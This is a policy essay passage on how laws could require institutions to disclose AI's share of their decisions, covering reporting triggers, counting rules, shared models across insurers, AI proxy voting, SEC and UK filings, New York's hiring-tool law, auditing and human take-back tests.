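Disclosure rules for AI also shouldn't rely on a percentage alone. The 5% rule would not have required Engine No. 1 to disclose its stake in Exxon, and other shareholders learned of its campaign because it had to ask for their votes. An AI system that shortlists hospital sites doesn't need votes, so its influence would not come to light this way. The UK's second test is a better model for this kind of power because it covers anyone who can choose most of a board, even if they own no shares.

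## What would count as a reportable stake

A *reportable stake* is an amount or kind of AI influence that would trigger a duty to disclose. AI influences institutions in too many ways to measure with a single percentage, so a legislator would have to choose among several triggers or combine them.

### Six candidate triggers

| Trigger | Illustrative level | Can anyone count it? | Easiest way to avoid it | Does it catch agenda control? |
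|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one class of decisions | AI makes half of an employer's dismissals | Yes, from logs, if AI decides alone | Add an approval step that nobody takes seriously | Only if filtering counts as deciding |
| Authority to commit money | Agents may commit 5% of yearly spending without approval | Yes, from the permission list | Split the authority between agents or subsidiaries | No |
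| One model across a sector | A model decides a quarter of all insurance claims | Only with figures from every firm | Sell the model under several names | Only if filtering counts as deciding |
| Power over votes or rules | AI recommends how to vote, or drafts a regulation | As a yes or no | Call the tool research software | Yes |
| A fast rise | AI's share of a class grows by ten points in a year | Yes, if the method stays the same | Grow by nine points every year | Only if the underlying measure does |
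| Loss of the ability to take work back | Staff could not resume the work within 60 days | With a practice run | Keep people on the payroll who no longer do the work | Partly |

The levels are only illustrations. No published proposal appears to contain any of these triggers in finished form, but most adapt an existing idea. The single-class trigger follows share law. Researchers studying gradual disempowerment suggested tracking unsupervised AI spending and AI's role in making policy, but gave no level at which to report either. Financial regulators already monitor reliance on shared suppliers, and Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The fast-rise trigger turns Boudreaux's interest in trends into a rule.

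For a single class of decisions, the trigger works only if it counts rubber-stamped approvals as well as the decisions that AI makes alone. Whether it detects agenda control depends on what counts as one decision. For the vacancy with 300 applicants, AI's share is 90% if every application counts as a decision, and zero if only the appointment does.

Spending authority is easier to count. A fixed threshold in euros would suit only firms of a certain size, since €1 million a year is a lot for a building supplies wholesaler and very little for a supermarket chain. A percentage of yearly spending works for both. The wholesaler described earlier buys €18.4 million of goods a year and lets its agents commit up to €3.65 million of that on their own, or about 20%. But this trigger would never apply to a tool that narrows forty suppliers to two and leaves the purchase to a manager, because the tool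 commits no money.

A rise in the share of decisions delegated to AI can be a useful trigger for reporting while the share is still low. Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If that had been a share of decisions, it would have met a ten-point trigger within six months but not a 50% trigger. Institutions should measure the rise in percentage points, because a share that doubles from 0.5% to 1% hardly matters. They should also measure it from a fixed starting year. Otherwise an institution could add nine points a year and go from zero to 90% in a decade without reporting.

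Chan and colleagues suggest reading measures together, and would see reason for significant concern if a company used AI more in its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work also increased. A reporting trigger that required both increases would ignore delegation that was going well, and so produce fewer pointless filings. But the gradual disempowerment argument is partly about delegation that goes well. A company could also keep its defect count down by checking less, so a regulator would have to require checks on a random sample of constant size.

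Personnel departments already know the number and seniority of the people in each team, which gives a rough measure of lost staff. Chan and colleagues propose tracking both at AI developers, but point out that headcount also depends on funding and the labour market. It could even rise as automation advances, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Payroll figures also don't show whether someone who last decided a claim three years ago could still do it. A practice run without the AI system is better evidence, and can uncover some agenda control too if it includes drawing up the options. For example, it could show that a hospital board's staff can compare two sites but can no longer find ten, which a count of the board's votes would not show.

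The trigger for votes and rules is the only one in the table designed to catch agenda control. It adapts the UK's board-appointment test. A ministry would report that AI had drafted a regulation or shortlisted the options for it, however much of its other work AI did. The trigger is vague, because someone could argue that AI drafted the regulation even if a civil servant only asked a chatbot to shorten one paragraph. A ministry may also say that AI only helped with research when it wrote the whole text and an official then edited it heavily. The duty would be clearer if it applied when AI produced the first full draft or removed options before an official saw them.

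### How the counting rule decides who reports

Suppose a law requires an institution to report once AI's share of its decisions passes 50%. The imaginary benefits agency has four figures for the same year.

| Counting rule | AI's share | Must the agency report? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions AI makes alone, by number | 60% | Yes |
| Decisions AI makes alone, by money | 4.5% | No |
| Including unchecked approvals, by number | 87.3% | Yes |
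| Including unchecked approvals, by money | 45.2% | No |

The agency's work is identical in all four rows. If the law let the agency choose the counting rule, it could pick the second row and would have to report only after AI alone decided more than 30,500 of the 39,000 new claims, or 78% of them. A threshold therefore means little without a counting rule, and lawmakers could spend months debating 40% or 50% while leaving the more important choice to a technical annex.

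The fourth row is also close enough to the reporting threshold that chance, such as how alert one clerk was during the test, could determine whether the agency files. The 45.2% is based on a test in which staff caught 15 of 50 planted errors. If they had caught 11, the share would be 49.9%, and if they had caught ten, it would be 51%.

A regulator could deal with this by requiring a report whenever the upper end of the margin of error passes the threshold. Measured by money, the agency's range was 37% to 52%, so it would have to report. If the agency planted 500 errors and staff again caught 30%, the range would end at about 48% and the agency would be exempt. This gives institutions a reason to test properly, since the wider margin of error from a small test would make them more likely to have to report.

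Applying the 50% threshold separately to each class of decisions solves more of the problem. AI decides all of the renewals and none of the contracts, so the agency must report on renewals and not on contracts. Counting by number or by money makes no difference here, because all decisions within a class are worth the same. For new claims, whether the agency must report depends on whether unchecked approvals count as AI decisions, since AI's share is 70% if they do and zero if they don't. Real classes are less uniform, but the example suggests that legislators could avoid most of the argument about weighting and concentrate on how to count unchecked approvals.

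### One model behind fifteen insurers

A trigger that looks at one institution at a time can miss a model that many institutions share. Imagine twenty insurers, each with 5% of the market and of its claims. Each delegates 60% of its claims to AI, and fifteen of them use the same model. Each of the fifteen then accounts for

5% × 60% = 3%

of the sector's claims through that model, and together they account for 15 × 3%, or 45%.

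With a trigger at 50% of an insurer's own claims, all twenty would report the same 60%, and the figures wouldn't distinguish the fifteen that share a model from the five that don't. With a trigger at 5% of the sector's claims, no insurer would report anything. The shared model's 45% of the sector's claims appears only when someone adds up the claims by model. If the trigger were a quarter of the sector's claims for any one model, the ninth insurer to adopt the shared model would push it past the trigger, from 24% to 27%, probably without knowing who the other eight were.

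Sharing a model can make failures larger without increasing the average number of mistakes. Suppose any model has a one-in-ten chance each year of receiving a faulty update. If the fifteen insurers used separate models, at least one would fail in about four years out of five, usually affecting 3% or 6% of the sector's claims. If they shared one model, a fault would occur in only one year in ten, on average, but it would affect 45% of claims at once. The average is 4.5% of claims a year in both cases, but courts, ombudsmen and claims staff can cope far more easily with a small failure most years than with a huge one every decade.

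The shared model would also be hard to switch off. Staff at the fifteen insurers together decide 30% of the sector's claims. Without the model they would have to decide 75%, two and a half times their present workload. All fifteen firms would be trying to hire at once, so an insurer that could find enough staff if it alone lost the model might not find them.

Financial regulators have thought about this problem more than most, mainly because they worry about financial stability. In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, listed reliance on a few suppliers among the main vulnerabilities from AI. Its October 2025 follow-up discussed indicators that authorities could monitor, such as how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated supply is and how easily firms could replace the supplier. The board's approach relies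 on monitoring by authorities and does not set a percentage at which a firm or supplier must report.

The EU already collects some of the relevant data. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, they assess how hard it would be to replace the supplier or bring the work back in-house. Supervisors who combine the registers can find suppliers that many firms share.

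These measures count contracts and suppliers, not decisions. A supervisor who combined the twenty insurers' registers would learn that 75% of firms used one supplier, which overstates its 45% share of claims. If only two insurers used the supplier but those two dominated the market, the registers would understate its share. The Bank of England's 2024 survey also doesn't measure decisions. It found that the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44% of those that firms named, but not how many decisions their models made. If the registers also listed how many decisions the model under each contract made or shaped last year, a supervisor could calculate each supplier's share of decisions directly.

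The supervisor would also need to know which model each product uses. If three software companies each resold the same model to five insurers, each reseller might appear to handle 15% of the sector's claims. A reporting threshold of 25% would miss all three, even though the model handled 45% of claims. That combined share would be a good trigger for further testing, but it would not reliably show how much the supplier controls, because the fifteen insurers might use different instructions and cut-off scores and disagree on many claims.

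Financial regulators have a better approach to this trigger in one respect, because they ask how hard a supplier would be to replace. A share of decisions does not measure that. A model that decides 20% of claims and would take more than a year to replace is more worrying than one that decides 45% and could be replaced in a week.

### JPMorgan's voting tool

AI influence and ownership disclosure already overlap in share voting. Fund managers vote at thousands of company meetings a year for the people whose money they invest. Many take recommendations from *proxy advisers*, firms that research each ballot. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis together have more than 90% of this market, according to a presidential order of December 2025.

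In *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, Saini (2026) reported on 7 January that the firm planned to stop using proxy advisers for US votes and rely on Proxy IQ, an AI tool built in-house, citing an internal memo seen by Reuters. The tool collects and analyses the firm's own data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. A lawyers' blog post, *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, “Proxy IQ”* (2026), adds that Proxy IQ also gives recommendations to portfolio managers and manages votes.

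The firm's own rules confirm most of this but show that outside firms still have a role. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), published in April, staff review only in-house research when deciding how to vote at US companies, but they may still read outside research on companies elsewhere. Voting services continue to administer the firm's voting instructions everywhere, and they sometimes decide the votes themselves. The firm hands over voting authority completely for one set of index strategies, and a voting service also decides its votes on other firms' US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds.

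The guidelines also suggest where an AI tool could matter. Many votes follow a fixed rule, and staff who want to depart from it must document why. A tool that only applies such rules has little influence of its own. Votes on executive pay, mergers, contested board elections and environmental or social proposals are decided case by case. An administrator chooses whether to send these to portfolio managers or settle them based on the firm's past experience. If Proxy IQ sorted these cases, it would have agenda control over the portfolio managers, because they would not see the votes it did not send them. Nothing published shows that Proxy IQ does this, and the guidelines' account of the voting process does not mention Proxy IQ or AI.

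Most of the candidate triggers would be hard for outsiders to apply here. Nobody has published how often portfolio managers follow Proxy IQ's recommendations, so the tool's share of decisions could be almost anything. The firm could calculate that share without much trouble, since it already records departures from its fixed rules and could record departures from the recommendations in the same way. It also lets its portfolio managers vote differently from one another. If they often split before January and rarely did afterwards, that would suggest the tool had influenced them, though a change in the ballots could have the same effect. The trigger for votes and rules can be applied without any of this information. The firm would report the tool because it recommends how to vote at major companies.

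The existing ownership rules would not require that. A firm has to report who holds the votes, but not how the holder reaches its decisions. JPMorgan files the same percentages whether its advice comes from an outside firm, an AI tool or an analyst with a spreadsheet.

### Could influence without ownership already be reportable?

The December order, *Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors* (Federal Register, 2025), raises the possibility that advice alone could lead to a filing. It directs the head of the SEC to analyse whether, and when, investment advisers form a group by using a proxy adviser to "coordinate and augment their voting decisions". If ten managers who each held 3% of a company counted as a group, they would have to report 30% between them.

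The order leaves the SEC to decide whether clients who coordinate through a proxy adviser form a group. Some accounts describe the question more broadly, as whether clients become a group by following the same adviser. The order also directs the SEC to consider making proxy advisers disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. An in-house tool such as Proxy IQ would probably fall outside any such rule, because JPMorgan does not sell the advice. A manager can therefore switch from an adviser that the government wants to make more transparent to an AI system about which the manager need not publish anything.

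The SEC's October report on the Exxon campaign is the best indication of how the SEC might answer. According to Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026), the SEC would apply the same analysis to any similar organisation that works through an intermediary, and would accept circumstantial evidence of an agreement. Mayer Brown's *SEC Investigative Report Addresses Possible Schedule 13D Reporting Obligations* (2026) quotes one example of such evidence, an intermediary that encourages bad press about a member who votes the wrong way.

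Suppose ten fund managers each hold 3% of a company and buy voting advice from the same AI supplier. The system recommends voting against the chair, and all ten do so. Together they have cast 30% of the votes the same way, though no manager holds more than 5%. On the SEC's reasoning they are probably not a group, because they have not agreed to anything, may not know of each other, and face no penalty for ignoring the advice. This is so even though the recommendation looks a little like the coalition's practice of flagging important votes to its members. The managers would come much closer to being a group if they had chosen the tool in order to vote together, or if the supplier penalised clients who ignored its advice.

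The case is even weaker if each manager builds its own tool on the same underlying model. The managers would then have no shared adviser to coordinate through, although their ten tools might still agree on most ballots. As with the insurers, each filing, or absence of a filing, would be correct, and nobody would have to report the 30%.

But if a manager delegates its votes completely, the outside service with the final say may count as an owner for disclosure purposes, even though it has bought no shares. The same would be true if the service used AI to decide, and the company running the service would file. So in the United States, influence without share ownership can already be reportable when someone holds the actual power to vote, or when investors coordinate. Influence that comes only from giving good advice that many investors follow appears to remain outside the rules.

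ExxonMobil's voting programme for small shareholders shows how large the gap can be even without AI. Shareholders who join sign a standing instruction that votes their shares with the board every year unless they step in. Wilson (2026) reports in *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* that more than 100,000 had enrolled by March 2026, with over 3% of the company's shares. That is more than 150 times the stake Engine No. 1 held when it won three seats on the same board. The programme has room to grow, because small investors own about 40% of Exxon and three quarters of them have historically not voted. New York City's comptroller calls the programme "robo-voting" and wants it to offer other voting options. Exxon rejects the description, and participants can leave or change a vote at any time.

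An AI company could similarly offer its users an assistant that votes their shares according to a few stated preferences. Each user could override it, though most would presumably forget that they could. If the assistant voted 8% of a large company's shares, a trigger based on power over votes would apply. The 5% rule might also apply, depending on how lawyers read the users' override rights.

Counting votes would still miss control over the ballot. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), which the SEC has been considering since September, would drop the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave their role to state law and each company's documents. If companies gained more say over which proposals reach the ballot and used AI to sort them, the AI would influence what shareholders vote on, even if it never recommended how to vote.

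### A bright line or a judgement

With a percentage threshold, an institution can tell in advance whether it must report. A judgement-based test, such as Colorado's "materially influence" or the SEC's idea of a group, depends on what actually happened. Either kind of test can fail, and share voting provides an example of each failure.

People often change what they do to avoid crossing a fixed threshold. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's guidelines allow it to pass voting decisions to an outside service when "approaching regulatory thresholds" makes that advisable. The guidelines don't name the thresholds, and the practice isn't improper, but it moves voting power elsewhere because of a number in a rule. An institution close to 50% could similarly hand some of its AI decisions to a contractor and leave them out of its own total. A reporting trigger for AI would therefore have to count decisions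 that others make on the institution's behalf.

Judgement-based tests are harder to evade, and they encourage people to keep useful evidence. After the October report, Legal 500 advised documenting independent voting decisions, which would help distinguish human judgement from rubber-stamping. But these tests also create uncertainty. Exxon's shareholders voted in May 2021, the SEC's investigation began in 2025, and its views appeared more than five years after the vote.

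Someone also has to exercise this discretion. Mother Jones reports that investor advocates and some former SEC staff regard the October report as an attempt to suppress shareholder campaigns on climate change. The SEC's head of enforcement was a lawyer at Exxon during the campaign, though the SEC says he recused himself. The December order singles out advice on diversity and the environment. Whatever one thinks of these policies, a government that could decide case by case whether AI had "too much influence" over a university, a newspaper or a charity could choose its targets. That is a strong reason for the reporting trigger not to depend on judgement wherever a simpler test would work.

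A bright line will often work, because it doesn't have to be a number. An institution can say whether an AI system removes options before the decision-maker sees them, whether an agent can sign contracts without approval, or whether staff have done the work unaided in the past year. These are yes-or-no questions of fact, and it is easier to prove that an answer is false than that a judgment was poor. The questions are crude, since a tool that discards one hopeless option gets the same "yes" as one that discards forty good ones. But a board choosing a hospital site from an AI system's shortlist of two would have to answer yes to the first question, even though AI's share of the board's votes is zero.

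## Who files, who checks, and whether disclosure changes anything

Once an institution passes a reporting threshold, what its report should contain depends largely on who reads it. A company can tell its investors in a public filing, report confidentially to a regulator, or notify the people a decision affects. The table applies these channels to the imaginary bank with two million blocked card payments and 400 large loans a year.

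| Channel | What the bank would probably report | What the reader could do | What the reader would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public filing | AI's part in the 400 loans, if a mistake could hurt profits | Sell shares, sue or question the board | The blocked payments, which cost the bank little |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Counts for each class of decision, test results and suppliers' names | Compare banks and investigate | Whatever the bank left out |
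| Notice to the customer | That software blocked this payment, and how to appeal | Contest the block | How many other customers had the same problem |

A law can combine disclosure channels, as the EU does by sending statements of reasons for content moderation both to the user and to a public database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require them to inform the public.

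### The dispute over company filings

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the SEC require listed companies to disclose more about AI. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. Companies would have to define what they mean by AI and disclose how their board oversees it, if it does. They would also have to report any material effects of AI on their internal operations, including job cuts and retraining, and on their consumer products.

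Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the committee's figures for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Only 40% provided AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed how their boards oversaw AI, while 60% viewed AI as a material risk. If these figures described the same companies at the same time, at least a third of those that saw a material risk disclosed nothing about it. More likely, the underlying studies counted different things. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, an April 2026 count by the business research group The Conference Board, puts it at 83%. Most large companies now disclose something about AI, so the dispute is mainly about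 what those disclosures should contain.

Before the committee voted, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) that existing rules already require companies to inform investors of AI's material effects on their results, risks and business model. He urged the commission not to write special requirements for every "new thing". Commissioner Hester Peirce, quoted in The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, feared that a duty to disclose board oversight could push companies to set up "a superfluous AI oversight function". That fear is reasonable, because such a function would approve AI use without scrutinizing it. The blog itself argued that the committee's proposal asked for too little because it left out the risks of using AI and the effects of AI used by competitors, customers and suppliers.

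Atkins's position depends on the legal meaning of *material*. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and for uncertain events courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. This test works for an AI system that could bankrupt a lender, but much less well for harm to other people. If a landlord's AI system wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and other tenants take the flats, the landlord loses almost nothing, and a reasonable investor may not care. An investor may also not care whether people or software made the decisions if the profits are the same.

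The SEC seems unlikely to change course soon. Atkins repeated his view in March 2026, warning of "a morass of information", according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a broad rewrite of the disclosure rules that would make materiality the only standard. Lawyers expect some of the final rules in early 2027, though a later administration could reverse them.

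### Reporting incidents as they happen

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) accept materiality as the test for disclosure but want the SEC to spell out what it means for AI. Their model is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a company to report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must also describe how it manages cyber risk in its annual report, Form 10-K.

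For AI, the equivalent 8-K item would cover events such as a model mispricing loans, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. A change of model would require a filing only if it meaningfully affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Companies would watch for warning signs, including unusual changes in their credit approval rates. A standing section of the annual report would explain how the company uses AI, who oversees that use, and which outside suppliers the company relies on.

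To find out what companies already report this way, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model classified the tone of those with enough text and rated 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral, though a positive tone doesn't make a filing misleading. Most of the filings concerned deals and financial results, and few dealt with risks. The largest technology companies filed very little. Amazon made 14 filings and Microsoft made 10 in almost three years. A deal or failure that would transform a small company may be immaterial to one that large.

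An incident item would improve the record of failures but would miss delegation that causes no incidents. A lender that moved every credit decision to AI without a mishap would have nothing to report. The annual section could reveal the change if the SEC asked for the number of decisions and the company considered it material.

Private companies would also be exempt. Before 2012, a US company with 500 registered shareholders generally had to start reporting publicly. Congress raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors, and excluded many employees from the count. A fund that pools many people's money can count as one shareholder, and Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to count the people behind such funds instead. When they wrote, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to file public reports. Anthropic's move to sell shares shows that the most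 relevant disclosures may depend on when a company needs to raise money on the stock market.

### What annual reports reveal

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify every passage about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed the risk substantively, meaning they described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

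Most of the rest named an area of risk without giving details. The researchers' example is "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations." Among reports that mentioned AI risk, the substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, even as mentions have become more common. Smaller companies wrote about AI risk less often and in less detail. On London's Main Market, 57.8% of reports mentioned it, compared with 6.4% on AIM, the exchange's lightly regulated market for smaller firms.

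The study's closest measure of delegation is a label for systems that carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. Jaworski and Sutton do not analyse the results for this label, because they have not checked how accurately the model applies it. Even a reliable label would show only that a company mentioned such a system. Supplier names might be more useful for tracing one model across many firms, but only 19.2% of the 2025 reports named or referred to an outside AI supplier.

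Of 9,821 reports, seven contained passages tagged as describing harm that AI had already caused. When the researchers read them, only four described a real incident. The researchers suggest that reports are vague because boards may lack the expertise or internal data to be specific, or may mention AI mainly to show regulators that they are aware of it. Boards may also fear that details would invite lawsuits. More training would help with the lack of expertise, but not with the fear of lawsuits.

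One person labelled the 474 passages used to test the classifier, all of which came from large companies. The line between a moderate and a substantive passage is partly subjective, though moving it modestly would probably still leave most disclosure short of substantive.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared companies' US filings with AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and found 1,901 in which a company that provided or used the system had filed with the SEC both before and after the incident. They then checked whether the company had named that type of risk in its filings from either period. "Never disclosed" in the table means that the company had not named it in either.

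| Type of incident | Number | Never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 65 | 100% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 64 | 97% |
| Centralisation of power | 40 | 95% |
| All types, including those not listed | 1,901 | 50% |

Centralisation of power is probably the category nearest to gradual disempowerment, and companies had named that risk in only two of its 40 cases. Disclosure has improved overall, with the never-disclosed share falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure has hardly improved for the three social harms in the table, where companies still missed 67 of 70 incidents from 2024 onward.

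Allmendinger and colleagues favour a financial explanation. A crash or a privacy breach leads to claims against the company, so it becomes a risk for investors, but damage to society rarely gives any one person a claim. The study cannot prove this, because it covers what companies disclosed and not what the incidents would have cost them. If the explanation is right, securities filings would reveal delegation mainly where it threatens profits.

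Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents involving AI systems they provided, but in only 24% of incidents where they deployed someone else's system. Most hospitals, banks and employers that delegate decisions to AI use systems provided by others.

If anything, these figures overstate how much the companies disclosed, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate output counted as disclosure of any later incident of that type. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The databases rely on press coverage, so they contain few incidents that went unnoticed.

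### Reporting lost jobs to a labour department

Some US legislators want companies to report to a government department instead. The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs and displacement to the Department of Labor every quarter (Grogan-Fenn, 2025, *AI Answerability*). The department would publish the data and report to Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in November 2025, and members of the House introduced a version in July 2026. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* still listed the bill on 23 October among the proposals before Congress.

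The bill would count the people who no longer take part, which is one of the things a decision share misses. But employers would have to judge why each job disappeared, as they already do informally. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that AI was the stated reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI because it sounds modern, while one that fears a public backlash may blame the economy. If a department collected only the stated reasons, its data would include both distortions.

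A New York State bill would go further. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies would report yearly estimates of how many people they had hired, displaced or not replaced because of AI. They would also describe the tasks AI performs and any human oversight of it, which brings the bill closer to a report on delegation than the federal one. The legislature passed it in June 2026, and in late July it was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature or veto.

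The fine for failing to report would be up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year. That would matter to a firm with 60 employees but hardly to a large bank. A firm could also describe its oversight in one sentence, saying that managers review all outputs, so the labour department would need evidence of what those managers do.

### When employers decide whether a law covers them

New York City's experience is a reason for caution about relying on such statements. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Before using such a tool, an employer must have it independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

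The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test. If it concludes that its managers give an interview as much weight as the score, it can treat the tool as outside the law without telling anyone.

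For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The remaining employers may have broken the law, used no such tools, or decided that their tools were not covered. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, so the low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. For the same reason, the public could not learn from the disclosures how widely employers use these tools.

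The city's own checks did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, which candidates can hardly make about a tool they don't know exists, and had received only two in about two years.

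A duty to report delegated decisions would have the same weakness if it applied only when an institution judged its own AI use important enough. One remedy is to require every institution above a certain size to file a short return, even if it has nothing to report. The return would list the AI tools in use and give a reason for treating any of them as exempt. In New York City, the 373 employers without a published audit would then have had to explain why they had none. Failing to file would itself be a breach, and a false return would be far easier to investigate than the lack of any statement.

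### What an outside auditor would need to see

Auditors would also have to deal with companies that describe the same system differently to different readers. An insurer might tell investors that AI handles 80% of its claims and tell its regulator that trained adjusters decide every one. Both statements could be true if AI writes the decisions and adjusters sign them. The company looks efficient to investors, while its statement to the regulator keeps it outside rules on automated decisions.

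US securities law mostly punishes companies for exaggerating their use of AI, which is known as *AI washing*. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over misleading claims about their use of AI, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director said his lawyers were also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) describes the current concern as mainly whether companies are open about how much they spend on AI and how likely that spending is to pay off. None of this would necessarily catch an insurer that told its regulator too little about who decides claims.

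A regulator could require the insurer to use one counting rule for all its readers and to explain any difference between its public claims and its filing. To check that filing, an auditor would need:

- purchasing records and login data, to find AI systems missing from the company's list
- permission lists with a history of every change
- raw decision logs, to recalculate the totals
- a random sample of the decisions that the company attributes to people
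- authority to plant errors without warning the reviewers
- private interviews with those reviewers.

The sample of decisions reported as human matters most, because a company that wants to understate its delegation will report AI's decisions as human. Suppose an employer reports that managers made 10,000 hiring decisions without AI. The auditor examines 200 and finds that in 30 of them, the manager had opened an AI score first. The estimate is then 1,500 decisions with undeclared AI involvement, with a plausible range of about 1,000 to 2,000. The employer's claim that managers decided without AI would be false, though the auditor would still have to find out whether the scores influenced anyone.

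The auditor's independence is harder to arrange. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor may lose the next contract. A regulator could assign auditors at random and bill the companies, but it would need enough auditors who understand both the software and the work. The regulator should also let auditors report when a company refuses access, as METR could when Anthropic redacted its findings.

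UK company boards may soon have a reason to want such checks. For financial years that began in 2026 or later, boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their material internal controls worked. Jaworski and Sutton think this could lead to more concrete statements about AI, though the duty does not set how specific those statements must be and does not apply to companies on AIM. If a bank relies on staff to catch its credit model's mistakes, their review could count as a material control, and the board would be rash to declare that it worked without testing it.

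### Using the figure to set a minimum

An institution can't tell from an accurate figure alone what it should do. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas, including democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They also suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable risk, alongside reliability and security.

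The wording of such a minimum would matter a great deal. On the five-seat board that decides by majority, requiring a human in every minimal decisive coalition would allow up to two AI members. Requiring humans to form a majority of every such coalition would allow only one, because two AI members could carry a vote with a single human.

Neither rule would prevent rubber-stamping or agenda control. A minimum would therefore also have to require people to catch a certain share of the errors planted in tests, and protect their control over the options.

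Moon and Boudreaux also propose assessing whether people could take decisions back from AI, and a high figure could trigger that assessment. If AI's share of a class of decisions passed 50%, a regulator could require staff to decide a random 1% of them each year without seeing the AI's recommendation. The benefits agency, where AI's share of new claims is 70%, would have to test 390 claims a year. At an hour each, this would take about a quarter of one person's working year.

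The agency would publish how long the claims took and how often independent experts agreed with the results. If accuracy fell from one year to the next, the agency would have to train or hire people before delegating anything more. The test would show whether the agency still has people who can decide claims well, but not whether it has enough of them, because one excellent clerk could decide all 390 claims but not the other 38,610.

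Some institutions would fail because the AI system is better at deciding claims than their staff ever were. Returning those decisions to staff would cause more mistakes, and claimants might reasonably object. A regulator could still want staff to be able to take over if needed, as hospitals keep backup generators, while the AI continued to decide claims.

### Evidence that publication changes conduct

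The best evidence that disclosure changes behaviour comes from US mines. Since 2010, mine owners registered with the SEC have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, even though the records were already public on a government website. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, and estimated that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. It also reduced labour productivity by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies made real changes to improve safety.

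AI suppliers have also responded to published figures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which suppliers narrowed the gaps between their systems' error rates for different groups of people after an independent audit made those gaps public.

In both cases the figure measured something that nearly everyone wants less of. Many companies, however, boast to investors about automation, so publishing a decision share might increase delegation. A board that learns its company delegates 30% of claims while rivals delegate 60% may ask managers why they are behind. Publishing a catch rate or the result of a take-back test is less likely to have this effect, because a company gains little by showing that its staff miss errors or have forgotten how to do the work.

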